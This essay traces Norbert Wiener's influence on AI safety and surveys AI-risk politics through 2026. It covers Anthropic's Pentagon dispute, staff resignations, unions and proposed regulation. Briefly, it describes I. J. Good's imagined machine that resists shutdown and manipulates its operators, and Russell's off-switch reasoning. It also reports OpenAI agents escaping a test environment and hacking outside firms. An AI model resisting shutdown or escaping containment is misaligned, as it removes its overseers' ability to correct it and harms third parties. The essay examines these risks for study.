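If Good learned this worry from anyone, it was more likely Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control. Wiener may have influenced Good indirectly, since he had met Turing in England in 1947 and discussed cybernetics with him. But Turing worried about machines becoming cleverer than people, which was not Wiener's main worry. Both men had also read Samuel Butler, so any ideas they shared may have come from him.

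### What the founders read

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was the first long technical treatment of how to give a very intelligent machine good goals. It lists twenty references, six of them fiction and none by Wiener. Yudkowsky records that he first circulated a draft "in transhumanist community", which supports the critics' account of where AI safety came from.

But Good isn't on the list either, and the book depends heavily on the idea of a machine improving itself. Yudkowsky recommends the novels of Vernor Vinge, who had quoted Good on the intelligence explosion in 1993. So an idea could have reached Yudkowsky without its author being in his bibliography, and this may have happened with Wiener's ideas too. They could have come through the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who joined MIT while Wiener was still teaching there. In his 1984 afterword to a Vinge novella, Minsky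 discussed, among other things, the danger of giving machines goals. But working at the same university doesn't show that he got this from Wiener.

The rest of Yudkowsky's book is very unlike Wiener. Yudkowsky hoped that a friendly superintelligence would offer everyone alive a "six-billionth share of the Solar System" and endless life, whereas a dinner conversation about curing old age frightened Wiener.

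One of Yudkowsky's later essays does sound like Wiener. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device blows up the gas main, which throws her body clear. This is nearly the same story as "The Monkey's Paw," which Wiener cited. But people have told stories about badly worded wishes for thousands of years, so Yudkowsky could have thought of his without Wiener.

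The best evidence that Wiener wasn't a remembered founder comes from inside the field. Luke Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), when he compiled a timeline of important ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk up to 1993. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, has no entry for Wiener. Here are four of the ideas he listed, with what Wiener thought about each:

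| Idea | Earliest source in the timeline | Wiener's position |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people as the dominant power on Earth | Samuel Butler, 1863 | Dismissed it in 1954 and took it seriously by 1959 |
| A machine follows its orders to a terrible result | Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", 1947 | His central warning, in print from 1950 |
| Machines design better machines, faster and faster | Good, 1959, after hints from John von Neumann | Never argued it |
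| A machine prevents people from switching it off | Good, 1970 | Never argued it, but feared people wouldn't know when to use the switch |

So AI safety could not have inherited two of the four worries from Wiener, including the one most people now associate with AI risk. Wiener's machine doesn't resist being switched off, but Good imagined one that does. It recommends its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who don't fear for their jobs, and later replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".

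The timeline credits Wiener's most distinctive idea to a short story by Williamson, in which robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who objects. The story came out before Wiener wrote on the subject. Wiener put his version very clearly in the 1949 draft for The New York Times, warning that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". But the newspaper never printed the draft, so it can't have influenced the founders.

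Wiener does appear once on Muehlhauser's page, in a comment Muehlhauser added the same day. It quotes a 1974 article by the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi about Wiener's "slave paradox", the conflict between intelligence and obedience. Versenyi argued that we could make an intelligent robot perfectly safe only if we knew all our purposes exactly, now and in every future situation. This argument comes directly from Wiener and is close to what Yudkowsky later argued, so Wiener's idea could have reached AI safety by at least this path.

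When a reader asked what the timeline was for, Muehlhauser answered that it might help people predict how often others reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He also said he had found no good ideas in the old literature that were new to him. From his point of view, the field had not needed these writers, including Wiener.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) fits the same history. It quotes Good's 1965 argument in its first chapter and suggests that Good may have been the first to state the argument's essentials. Muehlhauser traces many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published to the Extropians' mailing list, which started in 1991. The list's early discussions were private, so someone there may have been recommending Wiener.

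### The two LessWrong posts

In 2013 Jonah Sinick was working on a MIRI project called "Can we know what to do about AI?", which looked at how well people in the past had predicted and prepared for the future. He wrote two LessWrong posts about Wiener. In one, he compared passages from the 1960 paper with Yudkowsky's writings, including *Creating Friendly AI*, and was struck by how much they overlapped. If the community had got these ideas from the paper, it would already have known about the overlap in 2013.

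His post on jobs, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, was much less admiring. Sinick concluded that Wiener's forecast looked naive in hindsight and that Wiener had not absorbed conventional economics. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky to explain why. Suppose a hot dog takes 2 units of labor, a bun takes 1, and the economy has 30 units:

10 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 30

That makes ten hot dogs in ten buns. If a machine cuts the labor in a hot dog to 1 unit, some workers move over to buns:

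15 × 1 + 15 × 1 = 30

Everybody still has a job, and there are five more hot dogs to eat.

The example is correct, but it assumes there are still buns for people to make. If machines could make both without any labor, the 30 units would have nowhere to go.

Several commenters defended Wiener along these lines. One wrote that the revolution Wiener had in mind, in which machines make the human brain less valuable, hadn't really happened yet, because machines had so far mostly replaced human limbs. Another pointed out that horses used to do productive work and now mostly don't, and that the share of American men in the labor force had fallen from 87.5 percent to 70 percent since 1950. Sinick reasonably answered that more men were studying, more were living into retirement, and more had wives with jobs.

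Another commenter argued that if Wiener had expected a crisis soon, he was wrong about how fast AI would develop, not about economics. The commenter hadn't found a time scale in Wiener's writing, but Wiener gave one of ten to twenty years in his letter to Reuther. The letter supports Sinick on the forecast, but it also supports the commenter's explanation of the mistake, since Wiener thought machines would very soon handle nearly all routine judgment.

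Sinick conceded some of this. He said he hadn't looked into the case very deeply because he had decided it "doesn't have high relevance".

The two posts suggest that this community was ready to take up Wiener's argument about purposes and set aside his argument about workers. But they are only two posts by one person, and several of his readers disagreed with him. Sinick was also checking whether old forecasts had come true, so he had a good reason to dwell on the one that hadn't. Neither post discusses whether Wiener was right to take the workers' side, which doesn't depend on the forecast.

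### Russell's sentence

Russell did more than anyone else to make Wiener famous in AI safety. At a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2017, Russell (2017) asked what could be bad about better AI. His slides put a 1951 remark by Turing next to Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine, followed by King Midas, dated "c540 BCE". MIRI, whose timeline had left Wiener out, has a similar set of slides on its website, in which Russell puts Wiener's sentence under the heading "Value misalignment".

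Wiener wrote of a machine with which we cannot "efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts too fast for us to have the data we would need. In Russell's slides this becomes "cannot interfere effectively", followed by an ellipsis. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* has the same wording and ellipsis, so it almost certainly took the quotation from Russell, or from the same source as Russell, rather than from Wiener's paper in *Science*. Many people who quote Wiener today probably know him only through this altered quotation.

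The dots matter, because they replace the part about speed. Without it, the sentence sounds like a warning about any machine we can't control.

Russell and three colleagues also opened a 2016 technical paper on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" with the sentence, calling it one of the earliest explanations of the problem. They proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and work it out from how they behave.

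A small example, based on a follow-up paper about off switches, shows why uncertainty helps. A robot is considering an action. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its owner would value the action at +10 and a 40 percent chance that he would value it at −10. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it lets the owner decide, and he switches it off whenever the action is bad, the expected value is

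0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain the action was good, it would expect 10 either way and gain nothing by asking.

Wiener advised people to be quite sure of the purpose before they start the machine, whereas Russell thinks the machine should never be quite sure what the purpose is. Russell took up Wiener's problem but rejected his answer, much as Wiener had done with Leibniz, and in that sense Wiener is an ancestor of Russell's research. The example also depends on an owner who can recognize a bad action in time, which Wiener doubted in the words omitted at the ellipsis.

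Russell's worry probably didn't come from Wiener. The 2009 edition of the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig already discussed Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's proposals for friendly AI. Wiener may have given him the best statement of a problem he was already worried about.

Adam Elkus, a writer on technology and strategy, noticed the same pattern on a larger scale in his 2019 essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*. He wrote that every generation of scientists and engineers since the 1940s had "rediscovered" Wiener's problem and proposed more or less the same solution. Rediscovering the problem means that they did not inherit it from Wiener.

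Elkus also complained that Wiener tells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice from the designer's point of view. Elkus's counterexample is Jessica, a fictional teenager who can't afford security software and is secretly recorded when someone hacks the camera on her hand-me-down laptop. Nobody lost control of a machine in this case, but the industry had designed its products for armies and large companies rather than people like her. Elkus thinks Wiener anticipated this kind of problem but didn't make it his focus. This criticism is fair to the 1960 paper but not to the letter to Reuther, which is entirely about people who have to live with machines that somebody else designed.

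### Everybody's Wiener

Since about 2019, people with opposing views on AI have claimed Wiener as a predecessor, or at least used his ideas. That year the literary agent John Brockman published *Possible Minds*, a collection of twenty-five essays on AI that took *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. The contributors included Russell, whose essay was called "The Purpose Put into the Machine", and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and has funded a good deal of AI safety research. The book is weak evidence that AI safety inherited its worries from Wiener, because Brockman had asked the contributors to respond to him. Tallinn had already become worried about AI by reading Yudkowsky in 2009.

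The psychologist Steven Pinker dissented in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He praised Wiener for explaining purpose in terms of feedback and for defending an open society against communism, fascism and McCarthyism. But he thought Wiener had also helped invent "tech prophecy", a genre of dark warnings about machines. He saw these warnings as in tension with Wiener's liberalism, because a society with good feedback channels can adapt its laws and customs to keep technology under control.

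Pinker's best evidence is about surveillance. Governments jailed and guillotined writers in the age of quills and inkwells, and today the most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. If technology made repression possible, Western countries should have become less free as it improved. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker's class not to work on speech recognition, because he thought government surveillance was its only conceivable use.

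He is less convincing on the wrong-purpose problem, which he calls "self-refuting". He says it requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains that still makes elementary mistakes about what we meant. But Wiener had explained why some machines can't be tested properly. For example, nobody can fight a few thousand nuclear wars to test a machine that would direct one. And a machine that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level may be pursuing the goal it has, without having misunderstood anything.

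The tension that Pinker sees in Wiener is also doubtful. Wiener disliked dictatorships because nobody can tell the dictator that he is wrong, and he feared fast machines for the same reason, since nobody can correct them in time. Pinker is right that a free society has more ways to notice a mistake, but they help only if it notices the mistake before the damage is done.

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old alarms about new technology, uses Wiener for the opposite purpose. In 2023 it presented him as the original "AI doomer" to make fun of the current ones. It argues that neither Butler's prophecies nor Wiener's came true, and that the press now takes a new set of prophets just as seriously. It also states that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" those of people in the field today. It gives no evidence for this influence, and the history of Good and Yudkowsky gives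 some reason to doubt it.

The mockery is fair for Wiener's forecast about jobs, which didn't come true by the date he gave, but not for his 1960 warning, which had no date and applied only to machines that people can't stop in time. A record of false alarms should still make us somewhat more suspicious of the next one. But a commenter on the post replied that Wiener's generation had been nowhere near human-level AI, and "we are now".

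On the left, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio used Wiener to argue against talk of extinction. His *We Need To Come Back From The Future* (Cybernetic Forests, 2023) starts from a line in *God & Golem*, where Wiener wrote that we can't settle once how people and machines should adapt to each other, but have to face the question "again and again". Salvaggio infers that aligning a machine with human purposes, as if these were fixed, would lock in the values of whoever holds power today. He would rather build ways for people to object to the systems that already affect them, such as the facial recognition programs behind false arrests of black men.

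This is probably the most faithful political use of Wiener, because it relies on feedback, his central idea. It is also a good objection to writing down human values once and for all. It is weaker against Russell, whose machine is supposed to keep learning what people want.

But Salvaggio also quotes a passage that weakens his case. In it, Wiener imagines a remote danger "involving extermination" and says that only a very careful study of society would reveal such a danger before it was upon us, which is a reason to study it early. Salvaggio adds that AI obviously can't threaten human survival, because if it could, the people who sign letters about it would stop building it. But many of the signers don't build AI, and those who do may think that a competitor would carry on without them, which is the same reason Wiener gave for not suppressing his own work.

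### From cybernetics to Silicon Valley

Some historians trace a line from Wiener to the other side of the argument, the optimists of Silicon Valley. The best-known account is Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), which goes roughly like this:

1. Cybernetics described machines, animals and societies as systems that keep themselves in balance by exchanging information.
2. In the 1960s, part of the counterculture liked this picture, because a system that balances itself doesn't seem to need bosses or governments.
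3. Stewart Brand spread it through the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books for people setting up communes, which first appeared in 1968 and recommended Wiener.
4. Brand and his circle went on to start the WELL, an early online community, in 1985, and some of them helped to make *Wired* the leading magazine of the internet boom in the 1990s.

By then people saw the network, or the market, as the self-balancing system, an outlook Barbrook and Cameron named the Californian ideology.

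A second path runs through the government. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider faithfully attended the weekly discussions that Wiener held in Cambridge after the war. In the 1960s he ran the Pentagon office that paid for much of the research behind personal computers and the internet, some of it near Palo Alto, though Wiener wouldn't have taken that office's money.

AI companies still show traces of the first path. In his 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", Richard Brautigan imagined a "cybernetic meadow" where people live among the animals, free from work, while machines look after them. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "Machines of Loving Grace" about how much good powerful AI could do.

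Wiener's influence on Silicon Valley's optimism is therefore better documented than his influence on its fears. Brand recommended Wiener by name, but Yudkowsky's bibliography doesn't include him. Salvaggio notes that people often call Wiener the original "tech-solutionist", someone who thinks technology can fix any problem. Turner's history helps to explain how he got that reputation despite writing about shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet.

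But the evidence covers some parts of the ideology much better than others. Brand learned just as much from the designer Buckminster Fuller and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had his own version of cybernetics. Wiener died four years before the first *Catalog*, so he could not object to how its readers interpreted him. They could find feedback and self-regulation in his books, but those who believed that free markets regulate themselves had to get that idea from someone else, because Wiener had attacked it.

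## Do people worried about AI today share Wiener's politics?

People worried about AI today differ too much in their politics for all of them to share Wiener's. They include the heads of some very rich companies, employees who have quit those companies, campaigners, the president of a teachers' union and a socialist senator. The company leaders' politics are the least like Wiener's. People who have left the companies, or never worked for them, are closer to his views, although hardly any of them share his interest in who should own the machines.

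### What the surveys found

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the most direct survey of AI safety researchers' politics. The survey, from spring 2024, covered only about 125 people who do technical work on alignment. About 55 percent called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. In a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, roughly 80 percent were progressive and two were conservative.

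If the 125 researchers were a random sample, the margin of error on the 55 percent would be about

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 125) ≈ 0.087

or 9 percentage points. But they weren't random. The team recruited them through online posts and gave $40 to charity for each completed questionnaire, so busy senior people may have skipped it. Many respondents also wrote in political labels of their own, and some of those may have been libertarian.

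The survey makes it hard to describe the field as a branch of American conservatism. It is much weaker evidence of respondents' views on capitalism, because someone can vote for progressive candidates and also own shares in an AI company.

Distrust of the military is common among AI researchers generally. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, most of whom didn't work on safety, respondents put relatively little trust in the militaries of the countries where they worked, while the American public rated its military among the most trustworthy institutions. Of the researchers, 68 percent also wanted AI safety to get a higher priority. So a researcher can hold both of Wiener's worries, though how people act on military contracts is better evidence of their views than their survey answers.

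### Military work

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to The Intercept (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage", for uses ranging from fighting to logistics. Leaders at all four had publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic.

Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon over the limits in its contract. The government wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic's chief executive refused on February 26, 2026. In his public explanation, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, used the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. His refusal invites comparison with Wiener's, but the two differed a great deal:

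| | Wiener, 1947 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they refused | A paper on prediction, and any future work that might help militarists | Mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that pick and attack targets with no person involved |
| What they still supplied | Published science | Intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations |
| Main reason | Guided missiles kill civilians, and he didn't trust the people in charge of them | Mass surveillance threatens democracy, and current AI is too unreliable for such weapons |
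| Advice to whoever still wanted the help | Ask the government office that owns the paper | Anthropic will help move the military to another supplier |

Wiener would have found much of Amodei's statement alien. It opens with Amodei's belief in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. Amodei was proud that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He also didn't object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. He thought they might prove critical to national defense, and he had offered to help the military make them more reliable.

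Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses. In his statement, Amodei defends only two exceptions and lists operational planning among the things Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already did. If a wider ban existed, he was no longer defending it.

This is closer to Wiener's position in 1940, when he was trying to build a gun that could aim itself, than to his position in 1947. Amodei and Wiener are closest on surveillance. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a picture of anybody's life. Wiener, who called the FBI a counterpart of the Soviet secret police, would surely have agreed.

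The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Amodei said the government had never done this to an American company before. In August a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later a different court upheld it. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News 2026) called the ruling a victory for the Pentagon, and *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc 2026) noted that one judge dissented.

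The refusal is evidence against a crude version of the critics' claim about interests, since a company that cared only about sales would probably have signed. The contract was small for a company that investors valued at $1.5 trillion that November, but the label could also scare off customers who do business with the military. Refusing also brought Anthropic a lot of favorable attention, as it did Wiener, so we can't treat the whole cost as a sacrifice.

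Other companies were more accommodating. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI (2026) listed red lines that included mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and claimed its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reported that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and five others had agreed to put their tools on classified networks for "lawful operational use". A company that promises not to help with mass surveillance but permits every lawful use may have made conflicting promises. If the law allows the surveillance, whether the company's tools can be used for it depends on which promise takes precedence.

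According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen the limits. This was braver than anything their bosses did, but they were defending Anthropic's conditions, not asking their companies to give up military work. Thousands of Google employees had asked for that in 2018, and Google let a contract for analyzing drone footage lapse.

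The critics are mostly right about the companies' military work. The companies' leaders warn about AI while selling it to the armed forces, and even the one company that refused some of this work wanted to keep the rest.

### Working for the builders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and then built a competitor. The usual defense is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it. Wiener faced the same dilemma over the automatic factory in 1949.

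Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that his former colleagues believe they can either stop and let "less conscientious people" take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't fix this while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing.

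Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 9. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that his post about the risk of extinction spread widely and that the heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown. People had quit AI companies with such warnings before, but this time important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks.

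One of those who stayed was Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, points out that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before there was money in large language models. This is evidence against the claim about interests, because Hubinger can't have adopted the worry for a salary that didn't exist yet. His salary may still help explain why he thinks Anthropic is the best place to work on it.

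The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, asked people who prioritize safety to leave the companies building frontier AI. In Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he admitted that he had played down the dangers for years because he needed to believe his own work was harmless. He granted that employees have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources. But he thought the companies' safety work wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because the companies mainly want that work to make the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally.

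Some made-up numbers illustrate what Bengio and the people who stay disagree about. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if careless people do its safety work, and an 8 percent chance if careful people do it. A careful person who thinks only about who would replace her should take the job. But suppose careful staff also help the company raise money and hire, which speeds up the race and adds 3 percentage points to the risk. That brings the total to 11 percent, so she would have done better to stay away. Nobody knows how large that second effect is, and people who work at a company have an obvious reason to guess low.

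Bengio has an interest here, because he also uses the essay to recruit for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. LawZero has no shareholders, and he says Canada and Germany have promised more than $200 million for its work. Wiener would have preferred its lack of shareholders to its dependence on governments. But Bengio judges today's companies much as Wiener judged those of 1949, and thinks none of today's is ready to build AI safely.

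In November part of the AI safety movement turned against Anthropic. The day before the company first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), signed by a long list of well-known people. The signers accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape control while in effect "racing to build it first", of using "safety branding" to court investors and employees, and of lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signers a rare coalition.

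The coalition was so broad that we can infer little about a signer's other views from a signature. People can accuse a company of hypocrisy without believing its warnings. Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's old institute, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for building AI faster under the name Beff Jezos. Steven Pinker also signed, although he had dismissed the wrong-purpose problem as self-refuting.

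Still, the statement is awkward for both sides. Critics have long said that safety talk helps AI companies raise money, and here a leading safety organization said so about the company most associated with safety. But if the whole field existed to serve the companies, it would be strange for one of its leading organizations to publish this just before a share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised by going public.

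### Labor and ownership

Unions are divided about AI mostly because it affects their members differently, which is also why they were divided about automation in Wiener's day. Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that data centers have rescued the construction trades from a slump. Without them, private nonresidential building would have been down nearly 8 percent in June 2026 from a year earlier. A coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March.

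*Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that electricians and plumbers joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in fighting limits on data center construction. Drivers have less to gain, and the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, want to keep autonomous trucks and taxis off the road unless a human "safety operator" is on board. Reuther's old union, the United Auto Workers, is somewhere between the two. Its president, Shawn Fain, objects to the idea that companies should use technology to cut jobs and raise profits, and says "it doesn't have to be that way".

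Wiener once complained that he couldn't get his warning past union officials to the workers. Today, rank-and-file members are pushing back against union leaders who embrace AI, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026).

The AFL-CIO, the federation that most American unions belong to, published its first full set of AI principles, *Principles to Protect Workers*, in October 2025. The principles ask that workers have a say in research and development as well as in bargaining, which goes further than the auto workers' union apparently did in the 1960s. When the AFL-CIO announced its *Workers First Initiative on AI*, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". She may not have meant extinction, since the rest of the announcement is about jobs, surveillance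 and the power of technology companies.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), clearly means what she says about AI risk. In September 2026 she said that warnings of rogue AI wiping out humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026), she called for an immediate pause on frontier AI that poses catastrophic or existential risks, and for a ban on AI that improves itself. In the same piece she attacked the "handful of corporations" that own the machines and warned that an AI bubble could wreck her members' pensions.

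If talk of extinction crowds out talk of corporate power, it should have done so in her case. Money doesn't explain her position well either, because her union trains teachers in AI together with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The partnership may have softened her positions on other questions, though. Mills Rodrigo reports that she doesn't support a national halt to building data centers.

Safety organizations have also begun to work with unions. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered unions, churches, conservatives and progressives behind the 33 principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, warned of lost jobs and of power concentrated in "a handful of billionaires and their machines" in its announcement (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). The AFL-CIO's technology institute, the teachers' union AFT and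 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the declaration, as did Pause AI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign about the risk of human extinction from AI. Stuart Russell, who made Wiener's sentence about purposes famous, endorsed it too.

The declaration opens by warning against an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement is still fundamentally transhumanist. It also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The institute had already collected more than 50,000 signatures for such a ban in October 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

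The cooperation also went in the other direction. In the spring of 2026, 40 organizations wrote to Congress about workers' privacy, discrimination and job losses. Their letter, in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), never mentions extinction. The AFL-CIO and several large unions signed it, and so did Encode AI, a youth group that campaigns for AI safety laws. The Future of Life Institute added its name in May.

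This is real evidence against the claim that worry about extinction draws attention away from present harms. It doesn't show a deep alliance, since signing a letter takes little effort. The AFL-CIO's technology institute endorsed the declaration, but the federation itself did not. The coalition also includes Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, who would disagree with the actors' union on most other issues.

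On ownership, the declaration is far less radical than Wiener's letter to Reuther, in which he suggested that the union go into the business itself. It has one sentence on sharing AI's benefits broadly and doesn't explain how. Its signers oppose monopolies partly because monopolies "stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship", which is an argument for a better free market. A critic who says that people in AI safety want to restrain capitalism without replacing it would be right about this document. But most of the unions that signed it want the same, and so did Reuther.

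### State power over the companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

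The signers didn't ask for a slowdown. In the text that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make one possible. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this with a standard example from game theory. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and the numbers show what each outcome is worth to them:

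| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if B slows down and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3. If a government fines each company 3 units for racing, racing yields 2 instead of 5, or −2 instead of 1, and both slow down. The example supports the employees' view that good intentions aren't enough, but it makes the companies look more helpless than they are. They could, for example, stop lobbying against rules without waiting for anybody.

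According to Axios, Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape the letter's language. That may explain why 1,200 people who fear a catastrophe asked for tools rather than limits, but it doesn't make the letter insincere.

In September the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI went further, calling on the companies to slow down together in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Benton notes that companies which agreed to do this would currently risk breaking antitrust law. That law exists because rivals who agree to produce less can usually charge more. People who already think AI safety serves big companies will be suspicious of a plan that lets the biggest ones coordinate, and would have good reason to want a public body to supervise it.

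In a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei offered a plan that included such a body. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but wanted a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would control their regulator. The signers of the statement against Anthropic made a similar accusation, and the unions and safety groups behind the declaration wanted a rule against regulatory capture in general. So people who want hardly any regulation and people who want much more both suspect Amodei of writing rules to suit himself.

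The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. A government that can block training can block Anthropic's too. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, since its rivals could use those months to catch up. But equal delays for everybody could help keep the leaders in front, and a company risks little by proposing a law that may never pass. It would be fairer to judge the plan by whether the evaluators and the regulator are independent than by who thought of it.

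Senator Bernie Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, and Representative Greg Casar proposed something much harsher in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the act would criminalize some of today's AI, which is a serious problem if the list of traits is too broad.

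The bill is the clearest case of AI risk concern without capitalism, because it would address the danger by having the government stop some of the richest companies in the world from building their main product. It goes further than Wiener, who didn't want to stop research on learning machines.

Wiener would probably also have doubted the bill because he thought government departments mainly wanted science for weapons, and the new department would belong to the same government that blacklisted Anthropic. Sanders and Casar want the state to restrain the companies, even though Anthropic was the one trying to impose limits in the Pentagon dispute.
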